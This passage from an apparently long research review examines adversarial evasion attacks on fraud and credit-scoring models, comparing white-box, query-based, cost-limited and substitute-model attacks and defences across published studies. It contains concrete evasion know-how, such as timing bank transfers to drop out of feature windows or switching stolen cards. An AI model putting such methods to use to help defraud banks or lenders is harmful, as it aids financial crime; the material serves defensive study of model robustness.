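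Zeng and colleagues tried HopSkipJump only on XGBoost because it was too slow for a full comparison. It reduced PR-AUC to 0.060 on IEEE-CIS with two seeds and to 0.185 on Lending Club with one. These results are close to Square Attack's, even though HopSkipJump used only the model's decisions. On the European card payments, however, PR-AUC was 0.002 under HopSkipJump and 0.774 under Square Attack. The original version of HopSkipJump has no ε limit. It starts with a record that already fools the model and then tries to bring it closer to the original, so it may have made much larger changes than Square Attack if Zeng and colleagues didn't cap the distance.

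### Valid records and mutable fields

The next table counts the records that changed the neural network's decision and satisfied the rules. The attacker had the weights in all of these runs.

| Attack | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules; invalid records filtered out afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys the rules at every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Obeys the rules and changes only mutable fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

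An ordinary attack on 26,800 loans changed thousands of the model's decisions, but only about four of those changes came from valid records. A lender that counted only those four might conclude that the model was safe, but an attacker who recalculates the instalment at each step avoids producing invalid records.

The Lending Club attacker did better with fewer fields to change because more of the altered records stayed valid. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions in both cases, but when it could edit every field, around a quarter of those records broke some other rule. For example, the data require that a borrower's open accounts not exceed their total accounts. The projection corrected the instalment but did not enforce every rule of this kind. The mask stopped the attack from changing fields that the lender or credit bureau controls, so the attack could no longer break the rules that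 link those fields.

The strength of the masked attack is surprising, though. It drove PR-AUC down to 0.105, the same floor that the attack on all 188 columns reached, while moving the borrower's own numbers by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The instalment can move further, because the projection overwrites it after the attack applies the cap. Even so, it is hard to see how such small changes could reverse the entire ranking. Someone should repeat this result and inspect the altered loans before relying on its size.

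On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect. The network depended heavily on fields that the payment company computes internally, and an attacker who couldn't edit them succeeded only 4.3 times on average. The attack lowered PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.412. In the rule-ignoring test, hiding the weights removed about 9% of the damage on this dataset. Making the attacker obey the rules and edit only the mutable fields removed 94%, even though the attacker knew every weight. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative, and a fraudster who controls more fields than it allows would do better.

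Projection alone protected the network on Sparkov, raising PR-AUC under attack from 0.005 to 0.440, probably because it undoes any change the attacker makes to a category. With ε = 0.1, the attack can only lower the true category's column from 1 to 0.9 and raise the others from 0 to 0.1. The true category still has the largest value, so projection always restores it. A real fraudster could easily choose a different kind of shop, so the 17 successes, which come from numeric fields alone, probably understate the threat.

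### Defences

Zeng and colleagues compared three defences: adversarial training, clipping and the ensemble. Clipping moves any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before it reaches the model. The table gives PR-AUC under attack. The attacks followed the rules and changed only mutable fields, except on the European card payments, where the fields are anonymised and have no rules.

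| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Clipping failed because the attack moves a number by a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely takes it past the clipping limit of three. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping made matters worse, perhaps because an unusually large payment is a useful sign of fraud and clipping hides its size.

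The ensemble did well only on the European card payments, where chance strongly affects the results. Its results are hard to compare with the others because one of its three members is XGBoost, which a gradient attack can't treat the same way as a neural network.

Adversarial training worked best on the other three datasets. On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the retrained network scored higher under attack than the original network did without an attack (0.316 against 0.308, and 0.453 against 0.433). This could be the flaw found in the previous section, where a model could recognise defaulters by the alteration itself, but training on altered records can also make a weak model better in general. Zeng and colleagues' defence table doesn't include the retrained network's PR-AUC on unaltered records, which would help to separate the two explanations. Running Square Attack on the retrained network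 would be another useful check, because some defences only make the gradient useless, which stops CAPGD but not a random search.

The benefit also depends on the type of network. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested five designs on Lending Club loans with an attack that obeys the rules. The attack targeted only loans that went unpaid, so accuracy means the share of defaulters that the model caught.

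| Network | Ordinary training: unattacked | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: unattacked | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training greatly helped two of the five networks and did little for a third. It ruined the other two, and TabNet stopped catching defaulters altogether. The result for Zeng and colleagues' network is plausible, but a lender couldn't assume its own model would respond the same way.

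### The comparison repeated with valid records

The main gap in Zeng and colleagues' study is that it doesn't include a black-box attack that obeys the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* fills this gap for Lending Club loans. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD and a search method called MOEVA, and required both to produce valid records. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that come closer to fooling the model, break fewer rules and stay nearer to the original. It doesn't use gradients, but it does need the model's scores. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), which introduced MOEVA, bases the search objective on the model's predicted probability.

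| Network | Unattacked | With the weights (CAPGD) | Without the weights (MOEVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Averaged over the five networks, the share of defaulters caught fell to 18.3% in attacks that used the weights and 18.4% in attacks that didn't. The weights clearly helped on VIME, but the search without them did better on TabTransformer and TabNet. So FraudBench's central finding doesn't depend on invalid records, at least for neural networks and an attacker who sees scores.

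However, MOEVA used 10,000 queries for each loan, running for 100 generations with 100 new records in each. When Simonetto and colleagues tried 2,500 queries in their 2023 preprint, TabTransformer caught 25.8% of defaulters, compared with 15.0% at 10,000, and RLN caught 1.7%, compared with 0.6%. The researchers tested nothing lower, and even 2,500 is far more loan applications than a borrower could submit.

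The same preprint tested attackers who couldn't query the model at all and had to use a substitute model. On Lending Club loans, they succeeded against ordinarily trained networks even without the target's training data, as long as they knew the rules the data must satisfy, such as the instalment formula. Without the rules, they failed completely. Hiding the rules instead of the weights would probably not protect a lender, because the formula is in any finance textbook and a real applicant doesn't need to know it. The applicant enters an amount and a term on a form, and the lender's own software calculates the matching instalment.

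## Attacks limited by what the attacker can afford

Zeng and colleagues let their attacker change each field by a tenth of a standard deviation, but a real fraudster is more likely to be limited by money. A new email address costs a few cents and a stolen card about $20, and a distance between records doesn't capture that difference. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) replaces the distance with a cost in dollars. This also lets us estimate how much hiding the model's weights is worth, by comparing the extra cost to the attacker with the money an attack brings in.

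### Two kinds of attacker

The first attacker has a fixed budget. They look for a feasible record x′ that changes the model's decision and satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where c is the cost of turning the original record x into x′, and ε is now a sum of money. The cost is the total of the prices of all the changed fields, so two changes cost more than one. FraudBench's budget worked differently: its attacker could move every permitted field for the same ε as a single field.

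The second attacker cares about profit, which Kireev and colleagues call utility:

u(x′) = g(x) − c(x, x′)

Here g is the gain from a successful attack, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit u is at least τ, the smallest profit that makes the attack worthwhile. The attacker can therefore spend up to g − τ, which grows with the gain. With τ = $50, the attacker could spend up to $50 to get a $100 payment through and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 payment.

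### What each change costs

In the IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments, the attacker can change three fields. Kireev and colleagues assume that changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20, which is roughly what a stolen card cost on US darknet markets. The attacker gains the amount of the payment.

Their credit data come from Home Credit, a set of about 300,000 home-loan applications. The attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields the researchers used. Applying at a different hour costs $0.10, a new phone number $10, temporarily transferring a car to another owner $100, and a fake diploma $1,000. To raise an outside credit score, the applicant pays someone with good credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from 0.5 to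 0.75 takes one deal, and raising it to 0.875 takes two. In general, going from s to s′ takes log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′)) deals.

These prices are rough guesses, and some matter a great deal. Kireev and colleagues charge $1 for every extra dollar of income, so overstating income by $20,000 costs the attacker $20,000. A follow-up paper, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), used different bank data and priced a false income at about $10, the cost of a fake payslip. It also replaced the flat price for email domains with separate prices. A Yahoo address cost $0.12, an address that required an internet subscription cost $50, and domains closed to new users were unavailable.

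A bank can test its model without knowing an attacker's exact costs. If the model withstands an attacker whose costs the bank has underestimated, it also withstands one who pays the true, higher costs.

### Searching by value for money

The attacker in the 2022 paper doesn't have the weights but can see the model's score for any record. The search treats each feasible record as a point in a graph and connects two records if they differ in exactly one field. For numeric fields it considers only a grid of values. It then works as follows:

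1. Query the original record.
2. Query every affordable record that differs from the current one in a single field.
3. Divide each improvement in the score by the price of the change, and move to the record with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat from the new record until the decision changes or there is nothing affordable left to try.

Suppose a model assigns a fraudulent payment a fraud probability of 0.80 and blocks anything above 0.50. The attacker can change each field to one alternative value, at the price given in the paper. The effects of these changes on the score are invented for this example, and they add up.

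| Change | Price | Fall in fraud probability | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Card type | $20.00 | 0.28 | 0.014 |

The search changes the email domain first, which lowers the probability to 0.68. It then changes the device, because that is better value than changing the card, and reaches 0.67. Finally it changes the card and reaches 0.39, so the payment goes through. The three changes cost $20.30, so if the payment is worth $15, the attacker gets past the model but loses $5.30. An attacker with a fixed budget of $30 would still count this as a success, but one seeking profit wouldn't attempt it.

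The attack also cost slightly more than necessary, because the search always took the change with the best immediate value and so included an unneeded device change. Changing only the email domain and the card would have brought the probability to 0.40 for $20.20.

### Cheap attacks on payments

Kireev and colleagues ran the search against logistic regression, boosted trees and the neural network TabNet. On IEEE-CIS, an attacker with $10 succeeded on 45% of correctly classified records, averaged over the three models. Each success cost at most 30 cents, because that attacker couldn't afford a $20 card. Raising the budget to $30 increased the success rate to 57%. They also report 68% for an unlimited budget, which is hard to reconcile with the 57%, since all three changes together cost $20.30 and a $30 budget already covers them.

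TabNet was especially vulnerable, with the attack succeeding on almost every record and making an average profit of $125. The attack's success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was poor, with an accuracy of 62% on balanced data.

On Home Credit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. The calculation counts the whole loan as gain, with nothing repaid. That is reasonable for someone applying under a false identity, but it greatly overstates what an ordinary applicant gains by exaggerating.

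### Why the gradient attack lost

Kireev and colleagues compared the black-box search with a white-box attack only for TabNet. For the white-box attack, they adapted PGD to the price limits and ran it for 100 or 1,000 steps. On IEEE-CIS, the black-box search succeeded more often at every budget they tried, and its successful attacks cost less.

As with FraudBench's Sparkov result, this doesn't mean the weights were useless, because PGD was poorly suited to the task. All three mutable fields are categorical, so the attack had to convert them to fractions, and rounding back to a real email domain could undo its progress. The attack also priced every change to a category at the cheapest available change, so it treated cheap and expensive email domains alike. Kireev and colleagues' 2023 paper identifies another weakness, that the conversion didn't require the fractions for a category to add up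 to one. The researchers fixed this for adversarial training but kept the graph search for testing, so they didn't repeat the comparison with a better gradient attack.

Kireev and colleagues' second comparison, with uniform-cost search, is more useful for judging secrecy. This search tries records in order of price and stops at the first one that changes the decision, so it always finds the cheapest successful attack among the records it considers. On TabNet, the attacks found by the greedy search cost only 3% more than this minimum on average, so knowing the weights could have saved an attacker very little on the changes themselves. Across all three models, the average excess was 80%, but the median was zero. A few of the greedy search's attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

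This is not surprising, because the attacker can change so few fields. If there were 60 email domains, four card types and two device types, an attacker could try all 480 combinations. Home Credit has far more combinations, but the paper doesn't report how close the search came to the minimum there.

Kireev and colleagues say that their search algorithms need thousands of model evaluations, but they don't give an exact number of queries. They capped the search at 100,000 iterations on IEEE-CIS and 100 on Home Credit. One iteration can involve many queries, because the attacker has to check every neighbouring record.

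### What hidden weights are worth

Uniform-cost search doesn't need the weights, or even the scores. An attacker with unlimited free queries could therefore find the cheapest attack from accept-or-decline answers alone. Hiding the weights costs the attacker

(c − c_min) + q · p

where c is what they pay for the changes, c_min is the lowest price that would have worked, q is the number of queries and p is the price of each one. Kireev and colleagues charged only for the changes, so their profits treat queries as free.

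In the example above, suppose the payment is worth $150. A fraudster who knows the weights pays $20.20 for the email domain and card and makes $129.80. Without the weights, the search takes seven queries, one for the original record and then three, two and one. If each query uses up a $20 card, the queries cost $140 and the fraudster loses $10.30, so secrecy makes this attack unprofitable. On a $500 payment, the fraudster would still make $339.70, so secrecy would reduce the profit without preventing the attack.

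The same calculation gives a rough estimate for TabNet. If a search takes 1,000 queries, a price of 12.5 cents per query wipes out the average profit of $125. At $20 per query, the search costs $20,000, which the fraudster could recover only by using what they learned on about 160 similar payments. Kireev and colleagues searched separately for each record, so they don't show how well the results of one search carry over to other payments, but an email domain that makes one payment look safer probably helps with others. Charging for every query may also exaggerate the cost, because in card fraud a query is itself a payment attempt, as *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out, and some attempts succeed.

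When a home loan would gain the attacker hundreds of thousands of dollars, even 1,000 queries at $10 each would hardly reduce the profit, so the lender would have to rely on noticing the applications.

A flagged query often costs the attacker more than an unflagged one, because it can get an account closed or a card blocked. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) recommends that researchers report both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can apply their own prices. Attacks that avoid flagged queries aren't necessarily cheaper. In an example about an image filter, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) estimates that an attack's 100 flagged queries would require 10 new accounts, while its million unflagged queries would require about 400.

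Monitoring queries can raise the cost of an attack much further. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a study of image models, the best attack cost about $20 without a defence. The defence compared each new query with the last 10,000 to find suspiciously similar ones. To avoid detection, an attacker had to keep sending unrelated queries to push the similar ones out of that history, which raised the cost to about $1,500. An attacker with the model's weights could have avoided both costs by preparing the attack offline.

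### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies support parts of this account, but the closest ones don't repeat the 2022 comparison on a fraud or credit model. FraudBench has suitable data but no prices. Baviskar priced the lender's losses but not the attacker's expenses. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, object that someone has to set dollar prices by hand for every new dataset. Their attack instead measures effort automatically, by how many fields change and by how much, and it requires the model's weights.

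The closest match comes from phishing. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used uniform-cost search against four types of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees. They measured effort in units, where one unit is a change that takes at most a day. The models' accuracy ranged from 93% to 97%, but evading each one took a median of two units.

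Limiting queries helped the defender only a little. With all the fields available and a budget of two units, a greedy attacker restricted to 50 queries failed on at most 8 more phishing sites in 100 than an attacker with unlimited queries. Most of the changes involved the same few cheap fields, so the attacker had little to search for. Allagan and colleagues also prove that if the cheapest single change is enough to evade detection on half the sites, the median cost of evasion can't exceed the cost of that change, whichever model the defender uses. The attacks on IEEE-CIS that cost 30 cents or less fit this pattern.

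Attackers can also spend money to create genuine records that change their score. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that rates people's product expertise from their Amazon purchases. The system fetches the records directly from the source, so an attacker has to buy actual products, but a modest budget still shifted the rating noticeably. This isn't a credit model, but a lender that scores applicants on their bank transactions could have a similar problem.

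### Defending against a budget

The simplest defence is to use a model that ignores every field the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues trained such models by setting those fields to zero. Within the paper's assumptions, these models are immune to attack even if the bank publishes the weights. But accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on Home Credit, where guessing gives about 50%.

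Cost-aware training is meant to keep some of that information. It is adversarial training that uses only attacks within a dollar budget. On IEEE-CIS it worked as long as the attacker spent no more than the bank had assumed. But training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three fields was better, which makes sense because $30 buys every possible change.

Training against attackers with a fixed budget gave poor protection against profit-seeking attackers on the Home Credit dataset, and they made more money against one model retrained with a $4,000 budget than they had before the retraining. Kireev and colleagues therefore gave each training record its own budget of g − τ, or zero if that was negative, where g is the attacker's gain from a successful attack and τ is the minimum profit they want. With τ at $1 million, the model is trained against an attacker who spends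 $200,000 to obtain a $1.2 million loan, but not against attacks on a $500,000 loan. Attack success fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. However, the bank has to estimate both the attacker's costs and what a successful attack is worth to them.

Kireev and colleagues' 2023 paper extended cost-aware training to boosted trees. The method first trains part of a neural network to represent categories in a way that resists the attack, then merges categories with close representations. The trees receive only the merged categories, so switching between two email domains in the same group has no effect. The table gives the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees.

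| Data and attacker's budget | Ordinary: unattacked | Ordinary: attacked | Merged categories: unattacked | Merged categories: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Bank account fraud, $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Simulated card payments, $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

On IEEE-CIS, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by 24.6. On the bank account data, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points, and the $1 budget there is too small for a $10 fake payslip. The researchers also balanced the data so that half the records were fraudulent. In a real payment system, where fraud is rare, even a small loss of accuracy on genuine payments could cost more than the attacks the defence prevents.

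A bank could also look for signs of fraud that are expensive for fraudsters to remove. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the few accounts through which a fraud ring collects its money. The paper argues that a platform could publish how this detector works, because a ring could avoid it only by shrinking its operation or paying to maintain many separate accounts. The protection is weaker against a ring that can afford those accounts.

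## Bank and card fraud detectors attacked through a substitute model

Most of the attacks described so far that worked without the model's weights had to query the target model, sometimes thousands of times, which uses up stolen cards and raises suspicion. In a transfer attack, the fraudster instead uses a substitute model to search for transactions that evade detection, so the bank may notice nothing until the fraudulent transactions arrive.

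### Why an attack carries over

Two models trained on similar data tend to learn similar rules. At most lenders, borrowers with high credit utilisation default more often, so a change that raises an applicant's score on one scorecard probably raises it on another. The sizes of the weights will differ, though, and the attacker has to allow for that.

Take the declined applicant from the earlier scorecard, who scores 1.0 and needs to get below 0. Suppose the applicant can't see that scorecard but has trained a substitute on another lender's loans:

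z = −2.4 + 4u + 0.4q − 0.02m

The substitute gives this applicant a score of 1.2, which falls to 0 when utilisation drops from 0.8 to 0.5. At 0.5 the real lender's score is still 0.1, so the lender declines. The applicant stopped too early because the substitute's weight on utilisation was too high. Reducing utilisation to 0.4 lowers the substitute's score to −0.4 and the real score to −0.2, which is low enough for approval. A safety margin can therefore make up for not knowing the real weights, but it requires a bigger change.

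A margin doesn't help if the substitute and the target depend on different fields. The attacker needs data like the target's, knowledge of how its fields are computed (which totals and averages, over what periods) and a reasonable guess at the type of model. An attacker who has no labelled data can train the substitute on the target's answers, but must query the target to get them. If a bank builds its detector on a foundation model with public weights, the attacker may already have much of the substitute.

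### From a bank transfer to the model's fields

The most realistic tests come from the Politecnico di Milano. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, used about a million online transfers from an Italian bank, in two sets covering 2012–13 and 2014–15. The bank had removed the real frauds, so the researchers worked with its experts to simulate new ones, which made up about 1% of the data. They trained the detectors on transfers from October 2014 to January 2015 and ran the attacks on the February 2015 data.

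The thief in these experiments has already taken over a customer's account, through malware or phishing, and can see a month of past transfers, about 18 on average for reasonably active customers. The money goes to an account the customer has never paid before. The thief freely chooses only the amount and the time, and the bank calculates most of the other fields from the customer's history. These include the number and total value of transfers in the last hour, day or month, and the difference between this amount and the customer's average.

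Suppose the customer sent €200 at 10:00 on Monday and €100 at 18:00. A theft of €2,500 at 19:00 produces a daily count of 3 and a daily total of €2,800. If the thief waits until just after 10:00 on Tuesday, the first transfer drops out of the 24-hour window, and the figures become 2 and €2,600. Just after 18:00, they become 1 and €2,500. The figures don't change between these moments, so the Milan attack tries only the moments just after each past transfer and just after that transfer leaves a window of an hour, a day, a week or a month. For 18 transfers, that is at most 90 moments. The thief calculates the fields for each moment, runs them through the substitute and sends only the transfers that the substitute classifies as legitimate.

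An ordinary gradient attack changes the calculated fields directly, and may produce a combination that no transfer could, such as a daily total smaller than the transfer itself. Carminati and colleagues also tested such an attack, assuming an insider who could write the calculated fields straight into the bank's system. Their simplest gradient attack evaded a neural network on 99.3% of frauds, but only 16.1% of the altered frauds also evaded a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees). Both models had the same training data and fields.

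Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, likewise worked out the calculated fields from the raw ones for card payments. Some of these fields can be updated exactly. For example, if a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including a current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. Working back from a calculated field to the raw ones is much harder. To raise a 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move seven other payments into the window, which would also change other totals.

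Shifting a payment in time can change dozens of fields, and recalculating them all during training is slow, so Melo and colleagues estimated them. For a busy merchant, they looked up the typical value for that hour, since one payment hardly affects it. For cards with few payments, they trained a regression model on exactly recalculated examples. They dropped the fields that these methods estimated badly, without significantly reducing the detector's accuracy.

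A card fraudster can also easily escape a suspicious history by switching to another stolen card, which resets the count of payments on the card to 1. Melo and colleagues tested random changes to online payments, with 500 attempts per payment and access only to the detector's decisions. The attack succeeded on about 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the budget, and switching cards was one of the most effective changes. The thief in the Milan experiments can't do this within one account, because the history belongs to the victim.

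### What the thief gains from knowing more

Carminati and colleagues compared four levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the thief had the bank's old 2012–13 data and had to guess the fields. At the next two, the thief had either the detector's actual training data or its fields, but not both. The substitute model at these three levels was a random forest. At the highest, the thief had the detector itself. The table covers the most profitable plan, five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 victims, or €24 million if every transfer succeeded. It gives the money stolen in millions of euros and, in brackets, the share of victims for whom the bank raised an alert.

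| What the thief had | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, guessed fields | 8.1 (68%) | 14.0 (22%) | 13.4 (26%) | 16.2 (5%) |
| Training data, guessed fields | 6.3 (66%) | 11.6 (24%) | 10.5 (34%) | 13.8 (4%) |
| Old data, correct fields | 8.3 (66%) | 14.6 (17%) | 14.1 (20%) | 16.4 (0%) |
| The detector itself | 7.7 (0%) | 18.2 (0%) | 17.6 (0%) | 23.2 (0%) |

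Surprisingly, the thief stole less here with the detector's training data than without it. The substitute trained on that data was stricter, passing only 60% of the planned transfers instead of 70%. With transfers of €10,000, it was less strict than the other substitute, and the thief stole more from every detector. The difference therefore seems to depend mostly on how strict the substitute happened to be. Using the correct fields helped a little in this table, but not consistently in the other two plans.

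A thief with full knowledge of the detector set off no alerts. Without it, the thief has about a 32% chance of robbing one customer without an alert when the bank uses a random forest, and about a 3% chance of robbing three if the chances are independent. But full knowledge didn't always bring in more money. Against BankSealer, the system the bank was actually using, the thief took €11.7 million with old data and guessed fields, and €5.3 million with the detector itself. A thief who knows the detector exactly could send the same transfers that got past it in the first case, so the €5.3 million reflects a very cautious attack and can't be the most that full knowledge allows.

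The experiment also doesn't test a thief who has the right data and fields but not the weights. That thief could probably train a model close to the bank's. Between the third and fourth rows of the table, the thief gains the training data, the model type and the weights together, so comparing those rows can't show how much hiding the weights alone protects the bank.

The choice of detector made a larger difference than most of the secrets. The thief with the least knowledge stole twice as much from logistic regression as from the random forest, even though the substitute was also a random forest. Logistic regression was a poor detector, catching 46% of the simulated frauds in validation, compared with 96% for the random forest. Carminati and colleagues don't report how much a thief would have stolen without a substitute, and it might have been nearly as much against logistic regression.

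Both sets of transfers came from the same bank, so the thief's old data was a very good match. A thief with another bank's records might do worse. Carminati and colleagues consider getting such data the hardest part of the attack, because banks rarely release it.

### Detectors that retrain

Banks retrain their detectors, and a fraud that gets through may enter the next training set as a legitimate transfer. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, studies thieves who exploit this by gradually raising the amounts they transfer. Thieves with full knowledge of the detector stole up to a million euros from thirty customers unnoticed. When the thieves knew less, the bank detected 55% to 91% of attacks, but often only after weeks, and average losses ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000.

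As a defence, the researchers altered genuine transfers to look like stealthy frauds and retrained the detector on the ones it missed. Against thieves with limited knowledge, this reduced losses by at least 32% and sometimes stopped the attack. Against thieves who knew the detector and the defence, it reduced losses by 18% to 84%. (One detector, which learns from analysts' feedback, benefited less and sometimes did worse.) So publishing the defence would weaken it but not make it useless. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and the bank would face these whether or not anyone attacked.

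*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023), a master's thesis from the same group, gives the clearest evidence on guessing the model type. It tested nine attacks over eight weeks against detectors that retrained every two weeks. Five of the attacks need only a model's answers, and their black-box versions used boosted trees as the substitute. The other four need gradients, so their substitute was a neural network. The table shows the money stolen in thousands of euros, averaged over the attacks in each group and over three strategies, from cautious to greedy. In the last column, the thief used the detector itself instead of a substitute.

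| Detector | Substitute | Old data, guessed fields | Old data, correct fields | The detector itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Boosted trees | 2,819 | 2,929 | 3,768 |
| Neural network | Boosted trees | 152 | 143 | 1,623 |
| Neural network | Neural network | 59 | 276 | 1,007 |

When the thief's substitute model was boosted trees, secrecy reduced the takings by about a quarter against a random forest, which is a similar type of model, and by about nine tenths against a neural network. Against the neural network, knowing the correct fields did not increase the takings of a thief using boosted trees, but it more than quadrupled those of a thief whose substitute was also a neural network. A field list may therefore help only a thief who has also guessed the model type.

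Some of this may have other causes. Biarese left a larger safety margin when the fields were unknown, discarding any transfer the substitute scored above 0.35 for fraud, compared with 0.425 when they were known. The looser limit can't explain the whole increase, because the boosted-tree attacks didn't gain from it. The neural network may also have flagged more transfers, including genuine ones, which would make theft harder however much the attacker knew. And in the 2020 experiments, a random-forest substitute worked well against a neural network, so a mismatch in model type doesn't always protect the bank.

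### Thirty-four frauds out of thirty-six

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher success rate on card payments in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the European card payments from 2013. They then attacked the logistic regression with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, which cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled the logistic regression, 34 (94%) also fooled the random forest. They conclude that a single attack could still evade detection at a bank that runs several different classifiers.

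The small sample is a lesser problem. If the 36 frauds were a random sample, the true evasion rate would probably be between about 82% and 98%, which is still high. The forest may also have missed a few of these frauds before anyone altered them. One of the paper's tables lists its recall as 0.95, while another shows no missed frauds. If it had missed five, the attack would still account for at least 29 of the 34 evasions.

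The size of the changes matters more. FGSM moved every field by 2.2, including the 28 anonymised components that make up most of the dataset. Each component is a weighted sum of payment details that the bank has not published. The components are ordered from most to least variable, so a change of 2.2 is especially large for the last ones. In the one altered fraud that the paper prints in full, the final component goes from −0.15 to −2.35. By comparison, FraudBench allowed changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

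FGSM moves every field up or down by the same number. It made this payment 2.2 seconds later and lowered its amount from 19.73 to 17.53 euros. Fok and colleagues infer from these small changes that the attack targets the abstract components, but the changes look small only because seconds and euros are small units. A fraudster could easily make those two changes. To make the other 28, they would need to know how the bank calculates the components, and then find a real payment, if one exists, that moves all of them in the right directions at once.

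It is also odd that raising the size of the change above 2.2 fooled no more of the frauds. A logistic regression has a straight decision boundary, so a larger step in the same direction should always lower the fraud score further. This counts against Fok and colleagues' suggestion that the records may have moved too far past the boundary to matter. Rounding might be the cause. The gradient for a fraud is (p − 1) · w, where p is the predicted probability of fraud and w is the list of weights. If the software rounds p to exactly 1 for the most obvious frauds, their gradient is zero and FGSM does not change them. The 36 successes would then be the less obvious frauds, which are easier to get past any model.

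The attacker also had the same training payments as the target model and knew which fields it used. The insider attack in Milan had these advantages too, yet only 16.1% of its altered frauds transferred to the target model. That attack changed one field at a time and stopped soon after the neural network gave the wrong answer, while Fok and colleagues changed every field by a large amount. The 94% is better evidence that a large margin helps an attack transfer than it is of what an outsider could do to a bank.

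### Sequences of purchases

Some lenders feed a neural network a client's purchases in the order they were made, instead of totals and averages. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, were early to attack such models, and they avoided two weaknesses of the Fok experiment. They trained the substitute on 35% of the data and the target on 65%, with different clients in each part. The attacker could only add a few purchases at the end of the sequence, as a real client could by making more purchases.

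Each purchase consists of a merchant category, such as pharmacy or bookshop, and an amount. The table shows how often adding four to six purchases changed the target's prediction. The first two columns of results are for one type of recurrent network, which processes purchases one after another. In the last column, the target is a closely related type and the substitute is a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in the sequence.

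| Prediction | With the weights | Substitute of the same type | Substitute of a different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on consumer credit | 86% | 56% | 36% |
| Client leaving the bank | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Client's age group, first dataset | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Client's age group, second dataset | 95% | 81% | 20% |

On the credit data, the attack's success rate fell by 30 percentage points when the attacker lacked the weights and the original training data, and by another 20 when the attacker also guessed the model type wrong. The 20-point drop is unreliable, because the wrong type of substitute did better on one age dataset and far worse on the other. The success rates include changes in either direction, so some of the 56% were good borrowers who looked like defaulters after the purchases.

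Fursov and colleagues varied the spending limit from 300 to 100,000 on the first age dataset and found no consistent effect, because the model relied mainly on merchant categories rather than amounts. But the attack kept adding the same few categories, and a second network trained to recognise altered sequences did so almost perfectly. Purchases drawn from a model of normal spending would be less conspicuous, though these were also easy to detect when they were all added at the end of the sequence.

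### Hiding whether the model has a defence

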